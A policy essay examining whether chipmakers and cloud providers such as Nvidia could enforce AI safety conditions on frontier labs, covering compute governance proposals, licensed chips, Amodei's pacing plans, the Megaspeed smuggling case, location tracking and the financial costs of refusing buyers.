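The supplier would also still choose the standard, and the existing candidates are weak. Suleyman suggested the 2023 commitments, but they don't specify what counts as a failure. The outside audits in the White House accord are more useful, but a contract would still have to specify how well a lab's controls must work, and whoever writes that requirement decides which labs get chips.

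An outside standard also doesn't stop a supplier from abandoning the condition. Nvidia introduced, softened and began to withdraw its guardrail clause in about two years, and users had no vote on the changes. Voluntary conditions are attractive partly because suppliers can change contracts quickly, but this would also let a supplier drop a safety condition when a large customer complained. The supplier could bind itself by fixing the condition for several years, or by giving an outside body the right to enforce it, but it would then respond more slowly to new dangers.

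## The case for governments setting the conditions and suppliers applying them

If a government wrote the safety condition and a chip company only applied it, the company could neither choose the standard nor drop it when a large customer complained. Mustafa Suleyman proposed this arrangement in 2023. He told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia's chips were "an incredibly practical chokepoint" through which the United States could impose its will on everyone else in AI, as Gordon reported in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’ to force adoption* (2023). Suleyman expected the terms for buyers to go beyond the White House commitments. He had an interest in the outcome, because Inflection AI, the company he then ran, had already made those commitments and the mandate would have held its rivals to them. Nvidia was also one of Inflection's investors.

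A government mandate has advantages over a condition that Nvidia sets alone. It can bind every chip company, so a lab that Nvidia refuses cannot turn to AMD. The officials who write it answer to elected politicians, and a lab that loses its supply can challenge the decision in court.

Export law lets US officials attach conditions to foreign sales, but applying Suleyman's version to American buyers would probably require a new statute, and he called the odds of AI legislation "very low". A rule written around Nvidia would also not cover Google, which trains its models mainly on chips it designs itself.

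### Why chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the theory behind such proposals in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They find four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI.

Computing power is detectable, because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas anyone can copy a leaked algorithm. It is quantifiable, so a law can set a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations and an inspector can check whether a lab has exceeded it. Its supply is also concentrated, so a regulator has few companies to supervise. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is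 the only maker of the most advanced machines that print them.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the amount of computing is an imperfect measure of danger, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. They also warn that control over computing could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small users from controls and giving the rest procedural safeguards.

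### The four tasks of a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues turn the theory into a list of duties. Governments, they argue, rely largely on what AI companies report about themselves, and those companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. The paper's remedy is a regulatory intermediary, a private company that applies a public rule to its own customers. Airlines do this when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. Banks do it when they keep records and block suspected money laundering. Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four tasks of this kind:

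- Securing means protecting data centres and the models inside them from intruders. A thief who copies a model can run it without any of the conditions that bind its developer.
- Record keeping means logging which customers use how much computing. The log can expose a developer that failed to report a large training run, and it helps investigators trace the source of an incident.
- Verifying means comparing those records with what a customer has declared. A provider might confirm who the customer is, whether a run crosses a legal threshold, or whether a model has the licence that the law requires.
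- Enforcing means refusing computing to a developer without a licence, declining to run a model that breaks the rules, or shutting down a system that spreads like a computer worm.

Providers still cannot see whether customers have run safety tests, but Heim and colleagues hope that further research on "confidential computing" will let customers prove that they have without revealing their code or data.

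The paper gives these tasks to cloud providers because they deal directly with the labs and can stop a running job. Providers already have similar duties, such as reporting child sexual abuse material. Few customers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, so most would notice no change.

Google is a difficult case because it both provides computing power and develops AI. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to in-house computing too, so that no company could escape them by calling its usage internal. But that leaves Google policing itself, and a government would presumably want its own inspectors.

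### What chipmakers and foundries could add

Cloud providers can police only their own data centres, and officials may not know about every data centre. A chipmaker's sales records would show who has bought enough chips to train a frontier model, and so which companies need supervision. The chipmaker could also withhold new chips from a cloud provider that ignored its duties. This would matter most abroad, where US officials can block a chip sale but often cannot inspect a data centre. Heim and colleagues warn that without wide international adoption, developers could move their work to countries with laxer oversight.

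A foundry knows how many processors it has made for each designer. Officials could compare that number with the designer's reported sales and ask where the rest went. Foundries also make the chips that Google and other large companies design for themselves, which would not appear in Nvidia's records.

In such a system, a regulator or auditor would judge the lab's safety and tell the chipmaker or foundry whether it could keep selling.

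### Chips that need a licence to run

A chipmaker could also build the condition into the product. In one design, offline licensing, each data-centre processor has an identity number and stores a public cryptographic key. A government agency keeps the matching private key and uses it to sign a small licence file that names the processor and gives an expiry date. The processor can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can forge one without the private key. When the licence expires, the processor stops or slows down until its owner installs a new file. To make this a safety condition, the agency would renew a lab's licences only if the lab's latest audit was satisfactory.

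Unlike a refusal to supply, an expired licence would also affect chips the buyer already has. The processor would not have to send data to anyone, and it would not need an internet connection because staff could carry the licence file into an isolated data centre on a disk. The agency could exempt owners with too few chips to train a frontier model.

The risks are large, though. Whoever holds the private key can switch off computing that a hospital, a bank or an army depends on, and a thief who stole the key could license anyone. Owners also keep the processors for years, and Nvidia's mining limiter shows how soon people may get around such a control. A well-known lab with investors and auditors would be less likely to tamper with its chips than a smuggler, so the design is better suited to domestic safety rules than to export controls. It would not affect chips already sold without the feature.

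It would also meet political resistance. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while the government held spare keys. It gave up after companies and civil-liberties groups objected. Nvidia already opposes "kill switches", and foreign customers might avoid chips that an American agency could turn off.

### Where frontier labs stand

Anthropic wants binding rules, but rules that apply directly to labs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote earlier in 2026 that the usual requests of safety advocates, including transparency laws and export controls on chips, were "not enough". In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan in three steps:

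1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the lab keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training processes.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify compliance.

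Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The embedded evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). They may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, apart from redactions for reasons such as security and commercial confidentiality, and may tell the public when a redaction mattered. Evaluators like these can see whether a lab ran its tests, so they could supply the evidence that chipmakers and cloud providers lack.

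Amodei likens evaluators invited in by AI labs to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the comparison fails because bank supervisors have an effect only when serious government penalties back them. The evaluators have no such backing.

In November, Amodei (2026) partly met the objection by asking for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He listed five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a lab could use a much stronger model to build later ones. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei also proposed that the government could block a model's release, and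 even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

All five principles regulate the labs, and at home Amodei relies on government agencies and evaluators to enforce them. He treats chips mainly as a way to stay ahead of China. The September plan would deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and crack down on smuggling and remote access. In November he backed three chip bills, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security bill would give chipmakers a duty concerning the location of exported chips, which would not affect a careless lab in California.

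Chip suppliers matter so little in Amodei's plan partly because of what he chose to measure. He considered limiting the computing that labs spend on making models more capable. As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Amodei came to prefer capability thresholds, which a lab may cross only with matching safeguards, because they reward labs for making models safer. Suppliers can measure computing, but someone inside the lab has to judge capabilities and safeguards.

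The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, would rather cap the computing used for AI research. Suppliers could do more to enforce a cap, but not alone, because a lab can use the same chips for research one day and for customers the next. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore calls for auditors inside the labs to check how the labs divide their computing between research and customers.

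OpenAI is further from this view of enforcement. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman called in their own essay for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. According to Parekh, they named no government role or means of enforcement.

### Geopolitics, elections and lobbying

A government that can stop supply on safety grounds can also do it for other reasons. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. It cited national-security concerns without defining them, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. A US official, Jacob Helberg, later said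 the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). That may be true, but a lab cannot comply with an undefined standard.

A statute could require officials to publish the standard, give reasons and hear appeals. Amodei, whose company had been subject to government action, asks for "a well-defined administrative process". The kind of rule matters too. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing falls on all frontier labs alike, while a regulator that assesses each lab's risk can single out one it dislikes. The rules that suppliers can apply most easily are therefore also the hardest for a government to abuse, although the group thinks well-run risk assessments would make AI safer.

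Rivalry with China might also persuade a government to impose no safety conditions at all. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing as China, so it can accept some delay. A slowdown at American labs would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy or steal. This answers the objection to audits and waiting periods, but not to a long halt. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

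Trade creates a similar temptation. On December 2, 2025, Anthropic's head of national security urged a Senate subcommittee to keep H200-class chips from China (Chhabra, 2025, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Six days later, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales there, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China can exploit. Conditions on foreign buyers of American chips remain open to this kind of bargaining, but a domestic safety condition should be less exposed, because China has little reason to pay for a waiver of tests that an American lab must run.

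Elections are a more serious problem. Heim and colleagues based their scheme on the 2023 executive order that set the 10²⁶ threshold, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than a year after the paper appeared. Policy may soon change again. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and want AI legislation, though the White House may resist, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

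A statute is harder to undo than an order, and Amodei would let states go further than federal law, so some rules would remain even if the federal government weakened its own. Suppliers' own conditions are no more stable, as Nvidia's guardrail clause showed. But unstable policy is a strong argument against putting the condition in hardware. Chips take years to design, and a licensing feature that one administration ordered for safety would remain available for the next to use as it liked.

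The remaining objection is that Nvidia could lobby for weak rules. It has more money and technical expertise than the officials who would direct it, and it has already campaigned against mandatory tracking of its chips. But a company lobbying for a weak rule has to persuade somebody, and its opponents can argue back, whereas a company that writes its own conditions doesn't have to persuade anyone. Nvidia can also lose, as when many Republicans joined Democrats in November 2026 in pledging to act on chip exports, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Their anger was about China, however, and may not carry over to safety rules at home. Nvidia would probably fight a cap on computing harder than capability thresholds because, as Parekh notes, a cap would directly reduce demand for chips, while thresholds would not.

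## Whether a supplier can detect a breach and cut off the buyer

A safety condition works only if someone notices when a lab breaks it and the penalty affects the lab soon enough to matter. A chipmaker can refuse new orders, but it cannot see whether a lab has tested a model. Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggest that a chipmaker can struggle even to find out where its own chips are.

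### The sample clause in practice

Suppose Nvidia put the sample clause into its sales contracts, so that buyers owed it an evaluator's report within 60 days of the end of any training run above 10²⁶ operations. The server maker would have to include the clause in its contract with the cloud provider, and the cloud provider would have to include it in its contract with the lab. If either company left it out, the lab wouldn't have agreed to it. Even if both included it, Nvidia normally couldn't sue the lab, because a contract generally binds only the companies that sign it. Nvidia would have to press the server maker, which would press the cloud provider. Huang described Nvidia's distance from the final users of its chips when he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that chips leak to China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in AP's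 *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

A cloud provider that has already promised a lab five years of computing cannot add a safety condition without the lab's consent, so it would apply to some labs only when they renew or expand their contracts.

Nvidia has two ways to impose terms directly on buyers who purchase through server makers. It can put a term in its software licence, as it did with gaming cards, and so bind whoever installs the software. It can also deal with cloud providers through its partner programme. Nvidia reportedly requires cloud providers in Southeast Asia that want official partner status to join a monitoring scheme (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). It could make partner status depend on safety terms in the same way.

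Suppose a lab finishes a large training run on March 1. Nvidia will not know that the run crossed the threshold unless the lab or its cloud provider reports it. A lab that wanted to hide the run could split it between two providers, so that each would see a run below the threshold. If the lab discloses the run, the evaluator's report is due on April 30. If the report has not arrived by then, Nvidia may suspend supply immediately.

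Nvidia takes longer to act on a report that records a failure, because the buyer can dispute it and Nvidia then has to wait for the arbitrators. If they take three months, which is quick for a commercial dispute of this size, they rule at the end of July. The clause forbids the lab from using the model until it passes, but nothing physically prevents it, so the lab could have been using a failed model for five months before it lost any deliveries.

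A better-drafted clause could shorten the wait, since some arbitration bodies issue emergency rulings within about two weeks. It could also let Nvidia hold back deliveries until the panel decides. But holding back deliveries would give Nvidia back some of the power that the arbitrators are there to limit, because a delay of even a few weeks can hurt a lab that turns out to be innocent.

### How quickly each sanction works

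Delaying a shipment is the mildest penalty. It affects the lab from the day the chips were due, and the supplier can easily reverse it. Much of the cost may fall on the cloud provider, which has to pay for a building and a power connection that it can't yet use. That gives the provider a reason to press the lab to comply, but also a reason to object to the clause.

Withholding software and support works more slowly. The chips keep running on the software they already have, and the lab gradually misses bug fixes and improvements. Losing repairs would hurt the lab sooner, because large clusters break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, many of them from faulty GPUs or their memory. Withholding security updates would be a mistake, because that would make the model the supplier is worried about easier to steal. Ending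 the software licence would be much faster. Nvidia's letter to the hosting company Sakura in 2017 got a result within three weeks, but a frontier lab would be more likely to go to court.

People usually think of the penalty as a halt to new chips. Suppose a lab and each of its rivals have 100 units of computing today, and each would add the same amount every month to reach 200 in a year. The supplier now refuses to sell the lab any more chips. The lab keeps the chips it has, none of them fail, and nobody else supplies it.

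| Months after the refusal | Each rival | Refused lab | Lab as a share of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 80% |
| 6 | 150 | 100 | 67% |
| 12 | 200 | 100 | 50% |

Twelve months after the supplier cuts it off, the lab has half the computing capacity of its rivals and could well lose its place at the frontier. The gap grows gradually, so over the whole year the lab can still do two-thirds as much computing as a rival. If it had already received three months' worth of new chips before the cutoff, it would finish the year with 63% of a rival's capacity instead of 50%.

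The lab also keeps all the computing power it already has. Suppose its 100 units are 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that it gets 40% of that speed in practice. It can then complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, so it could repeat the run that broke the clause a dozen times during its year without new chips. A halt to new chips threatens the lab's position next year but doesn't stop it from running a dangerous model now.

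To cut off a buyer immediately, a chipmaker would have to switch off chips already installed, which it cannot do at present. Nvidia says that its GPUs contain no kill switches or hardware tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that even if Nvidia found smuggled chips in China, it could not turn them off. A cloud provider, however, can close a customer's account the same day. In an emergency, the chipmaker's most useful power would therefore be a contract that requires the cloud provider to act or lose chip deliveries. That threat would not work against a lab that owns its data centres.

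### Nvidia and Megaspeed

No chipmaker is known to have enforced a safety condition on a frontier lab. The fullest public test of a chipmaker policing a customer is the Megaspeed case, which involves export controls.

Megaspeed is a neocloud, a newer kind of cloud provider that specialises in renting out GPUs. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

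According to a timeline that the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published in November 2026, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang said he first learned of the US inquiry that same year. Megaspeed later resisted Nvidia's inspections, though reports of his testimony do not say when. Servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them, and Huang told the senators that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes".

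In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, a decision Jensen Huang attributed to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. That month, US agents and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

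Nvidia stresses that it acted voluntarily. According to Gioino (2026), in *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*, Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a seller that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. This is evidence that a chipmaker will sometimes refuse a very large customter without being ordered to. But Nvidia refused at least five months after Huang learned of the inquiry, and only the month after the request for records arrived. It is hard to know what Nvidia would have done if no investigator had been looking at its sales.

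Nvidia's ban also failed to keep its chips from Megaspeed. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of them after the cut-off, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. The imports do not show that Nvidia broke its own ban, since other companies also sell servers containing Nvidia chips.

### What investigators have established

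Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in a December 2025 statement that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

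Nvidia publicly defended Megaspeed for a long time, although it had already stopped selling to the company. It called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". On October 29, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, in an interview republished as *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). A month later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. On December 3, Jensen Huang publicly conceded for the first time that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He added that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible and was still investigating Megaspeed and its affiliates.

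The public evidence indicates that Nvidia chips have reached China illegally and that Megaspeed's conduct was suspicious enough for a criminal investigation. Investigators have not publicly shown that Megaspeed sent chips there, and the November timeline lists no charges against it.

The government's conduct is in dispute. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). Commerce and the Justice Department, which said they were correcting inaccurate reports, say Commerce instead handed the inquiry over to Justice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have to explain this to the Senate committee, which has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

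Nvidia's decision-making also looks poor. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang could not recall in a closed interview on December 1 how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. Two days later he gave senators the explanation about the boxes.

The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). Mast also said that Teter's testimony "absolutely" contradicted Huang's (Paoletto 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Mast is a critic of Nvidia, and the transcripts may be less damaging than his summary. Still, if a chief executive can be this close to a customer,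 someone outside the supplier should decide whether a buyer has breached a safety condition.

### Why a skipped test is harder to find than a missing server

A skipped safety test is harder for a supplier to detect than a diverted server, because no hardware is missing. An inspector with a list of serial numbers and access to the building can count servers, yet even after its inspections Nvidia could not tell the Senate whether Megaspeed's servers had stayed where they belonged. A lab can also run a test badly, by giving the evaluator too little time or a weaker version of the model, and still produce a document that records a pass.

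By Huang's account, Nvidia acted because Megaspeed was reluctant to open boxes. A safety clause could likewise treat a refusal of access as a breach in itself, so that the supplier would not have to prove what the lab was hiding. Labs have legitimate secrets, so the contract would have to name an evaluator whom the lab trusts with them.

In his written testimony, the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang defended Nvidia by saying he believed it had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. If a supplier is at fault only for what it believes, it is safer not to investigate its buyers closely. The sample clause largely avoids this problem because a missing report is enough for a suspension, whatever the supplier believes.

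### Location checks and Fleet Intelligence

A location check can work by timing a signal. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the computer measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be less than 200 kilometres away. A round trip between a computer in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

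When a chip's distance is estimated from how long it takes to reply, its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Busy networks also delay replies, and a chip in storage doesn't reply at all. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is roughly where it should be, but poor at finding a missing one.

Nvidia's tool for detecting breaches is Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as optional software for monitoring GPUs. On November 30, 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. The software then covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than some single data centres contain. Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

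The customer installs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia, the program reports power use, temperature, faults and how busy each GPU is. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also use cryptographic signatures to confirm that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its built-in software. It relies on server data and communication delays to locate GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

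Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* explains that the dashboard displays the servers whose GPUs the customer has enrolled, so Megaspeed's unopened boxes would not have appeared on it. But if Nvidia knew that a company had bought 10,000 GPUs and only 9,000 were reporting, it could ask to see the rest.

Fleet Intelligence could help a little with enforcing a safety condition. If 50,000 GPUs ran close to full power for two months, the owner was probably training a large model, and a lab that denied it would have to explain the power use. A supplier could learn from this that a test was due, but not whether the test took place, because evaluators test a model by giving it questions and tasks, much as customers do, and the GPUs perform the same kind of arithmetic for both. The program collects only data about the machine, not what anyone asked the model or how it responded.

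The requirement also does not cover the main frontier labs, which mostly rent chips from large American cloud providers. Nvidia designed it to find smuggled chips, so it would not detect unsafe models at a California lab, whose chips may all be where they are supposed to be.

### Audits, incident reports and employees

To detect a breach, a supplier would have to rely on people who can see inside the lab. The most direct evidence is an evaluator's report, but a signature alone proves little. The report should identify the exact version of the model tested, for instance by a digital fingerprint of its files, so that the lab cannot test one version and release another. It should also list the tests, the time the evaluator had, and anything the lab refused to show. Evaluators embedded in the labs could check these details during the work. The supplier would need the lab's consent to receive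 their findings, because the evaluators currently answer to the lab and the public.

Incident reports provide different evidence because they show when safeguards failed in practice. Some incidents become public, as the Hugging Face breach did. A 2025 California law requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency-services office, but not to their suppliers. A contract could require the lab to send its supplier a copy of these reports.

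An incident does not prove a breach, because a lab may run every required test and still be surprised by its model. A careless lab may also avoid incidents by luck. If a supplier stopped deliveries after every reported incident, labs would report fewer of them. The supplier would do better to reserve that penalty for concealment and ask labs that report incidents for a repair plan. Employees are the most likely to expose concealment, so a clause could forbid the lab from punishing staff who speak to the evaluator.

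### How to tell whether detection is good enough

The Megaspeed case may show fairly soon whether a hardware supplier can detect a breach. If the census and the criminal investigation find all the chips where Nvidia counted them, inspections work better than Huang's critics believe. If chips left while Nvidia was inspecting, suppliers should not trust their own inspections even for a task as simple as counting chips.

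No comparable evidence exists for safety tests, but labs and suppliers could produce some. A few labs could let an auditor plant breaches. One lab might leave out a required test, another might divide a training run between two cloud providers, and a third might submit a report on the wrong version of a model. The supplier would then try to find the breaches using the evidence its contracts provide. The important results would be the share of breaches it found, how long it took, and how many innocent labs it accused.

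The share of breaches a supplier needs to catch depends on the penalty and the danger. Suppose that skipping a test puts a lab one month ahead of its rivals, and that a suspension sets it back four months. Skipping then loses the lab time on average if the chance of being caught exceeds one in four. That might be enough for routine tests, where the aim is to deter cheating. It would be far too low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the supplier, or whoever acts on its behalf, has to find the breach before the lab releases the model.

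## What a chipmaker gains and loses by imposing conditions

A supplier that detects a breach may still not want to act, because cutting off a lab means giving up sales. How much Nvidia would lose depends mainly on whether other buyers want the chips. In late 2026 they usually do, so a refusal would cost Nvidia far less than the size of its largest orders suggests. The gains are harder to measure, and most of them would go to other companies or to the public.

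### Nvidia's sales and its largest customers

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that, or 93%. The gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) was 74.8%. After paying for research, sales and administration, Nvidia had operating income of $77.5 billion.

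Much of this money comes from a few companies. Three direct customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's sales in the six months to July, and five owed it about $44 billion, or 70% of its customers' unpaid bills. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter, and smaller cloud providers, other businesses and governments for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Frontier labs rent chips from companies in both groups. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects demand from AI labs to make up about a quarter of the company's business next year.

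### The cost of refusing one buyer

If Nvidia refused a buyer that accounts for a tenth of its data-centre sales, and nobody else took the chips, it would lose about $10.8 billion in revenue each quarter. Its largest direct customer accounted for a larger share than that in the July quarter.

Nvidia loses less profit if it can avoid making the chips, because it saves the production cost, which is a quarter of the price. If it has already paid for them and can't sell them, it loses the whole $10.8 billion. The table uses the October quarter's figures and assumes the margin stays the same.

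| What happens to the refused buyer's chips | Revenue lost per quarter | Profit lost per quarter, before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia makes them and nobody buys them | $10.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Nobody wants them and Nvidia doesn't make them | $10.8 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Others buy half at full price and Nvidia doesn't make the rest | $5.4 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Others buy all of them at a 5% discount | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
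| Others buy all of them at full price | none | none |

Nvidia could afford even the worst of these losses for a while. It paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in the October quarter through dividends and buybacks. If it had lost a tenth of its data-centre sales that quarter, its revenue would still have grown by about 9% from the previous quarter, instead of 20%. Shareholders would also struggle to challenge a decision to impose conditions in court, because Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where judges rarely second-guess a board's business decisions.

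However, they could sell their shares. The loss in the second row of the table is about a tenth of operating income. If investors thought the loss was permanent and still valued each dollar of profit the same, Nvidia's market value, which was $3.7 trillion in mid-November, would fall by more than $350 billion. An executive whose pay and job depend on the share price would notice that drop well before any benefit from safer AI appeared.

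### When another buyer is waiting

Nvidia's position in 2026 is closer to the lower rows of the table. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the financial year to January 2028, and Kress said supply limited the outlook. Nvidia's finished-goods inventory had fallen from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion in six months, while its quarterly sales rose. Kress also called Nvidia's platform "fungible", meaning that other customers can use the capacity if one partner changes its plans.

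Losing a customer is more expensive when the chips cannot easily be sold to others. In April 2025, for example, the US government began to require a licence to sell the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China under earlier export rules. Demand disappeared, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase obligations it could no longer use. A chipmaker that refused to supply an American lab would instead be left with mainstream chips that many other buyers want.

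A shortage also makes the threat believable. If a lab knows that three other buyers are waiting for its chips, it has good reason to comply, and Nvidia loses nothing if it does. Without a shortage, carrying out the threat would lose the supplier $8 billion a quarter, so a lab that knows this will suspect a bluff and may skip the test.

However, the waiting buyer may be buying for the refused lab. Verdict reports that Amazon's cloud business plans to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. If Nvidia diverted a lab's chips to Amazon without a flow-down clause binding Amazon's customers to the same conditions, the lab could rent them. Nvidia would then lose little revenue by refusing the lab, because the refusal would not stop the lab from using the chips.

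A waiting buyer also needs somewhere to put the chips, and Nvidia warns that shortages of land, power and finished buildings can make customers postpone purchases. Nvidia could replace one lab's orders much more easily than all the labs' orders. If all the labs rejected a condition together and Nvidia refused to drop it, about 25% of its business would be at stake, or $29 billion per quarter at October's rate.

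The shortage may not last, either. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October. At October's rate of production, its goods cost about $29 billion a quarter to make, so the commitments equal more than three years of production costs. Nvidia plans to grow much faster than that, and it can cancel or reschedule some of the agreements. But most of the July commitments were due by January 2029, and if demand disappoints before then, Nvidia could fail to find another buyer for chips it refused to sell to one customer.

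### Liability as an incentive

A safety condition could spare Nvidia from paying for harm caused by a customer's model. This is currently a weak reason to impose one, because victims suing a chip seller would face the same hurdles as the plaintiffs who sued over Russian weapons.

A rough calculation shows that Nvidia's expected liability is small. Suppose an AI accident causing $100 billion of damage has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that if it happens, there is a 5% chance that a court makes Nvidia pay a tenth of the damage. Nvidia's expected bill would be $10 million a year, a tiny fraction of its profit from one large customer.

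If one successful lawsuit raised the chance of losing in court to 50%, and Nvidia had to pay the full damages because the lab was bankrupt, the same calculation would give an expected bill of $1 billion a year. Some US states let victims collect the full damages from one defendant when the others can't pay. Few labs could cover a bill that large, so Nvidia, which earned $65.3 billion in net income in a single quarter, would be an obvious target.

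Nvidia could also protect itself, without making anyone safer, by asking its customers to agree to cover its losses. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses from its Ohio guarantee, although Nvidia tells investors that it may not recover the money promptly or in full. Such a promise is worth least after a catastrophe, when the lab that made it may be insolvent.

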